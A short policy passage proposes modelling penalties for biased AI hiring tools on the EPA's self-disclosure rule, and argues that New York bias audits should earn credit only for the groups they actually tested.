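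Environmental law offers a model for regulators' fines. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived much of the penalty for companies that discover a violation themselves, report it within 21 days and generally correct it within 60. It can still collect whatever the company gained by breaking the rules, so that companies can't keep the profits by reporting themselves. People harmed by the pollution can still sue.

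A similar rule for hiring software seems better than immunity. An employer that published a low ratio, investigated the cause and corrected it would avoid most of the fine, while an employer that hid a low ratio would pay in full. Rejected applicants could still sue, and the employer could use the audit and the correction as evidence of good faith. Some employers would still stay silent for fear of lawsuits, so the city would also need a better way to find out which employers use these tools.

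An employer should also get credit only for what its auditor tested. Equal selection rates by race and sex would give the employer some evidence against a woman's claim that its tool discriminated by sex. They wouldn't help it answer a complaint like D.K.'s, because New York's audits don't have to cover deaf applicants.
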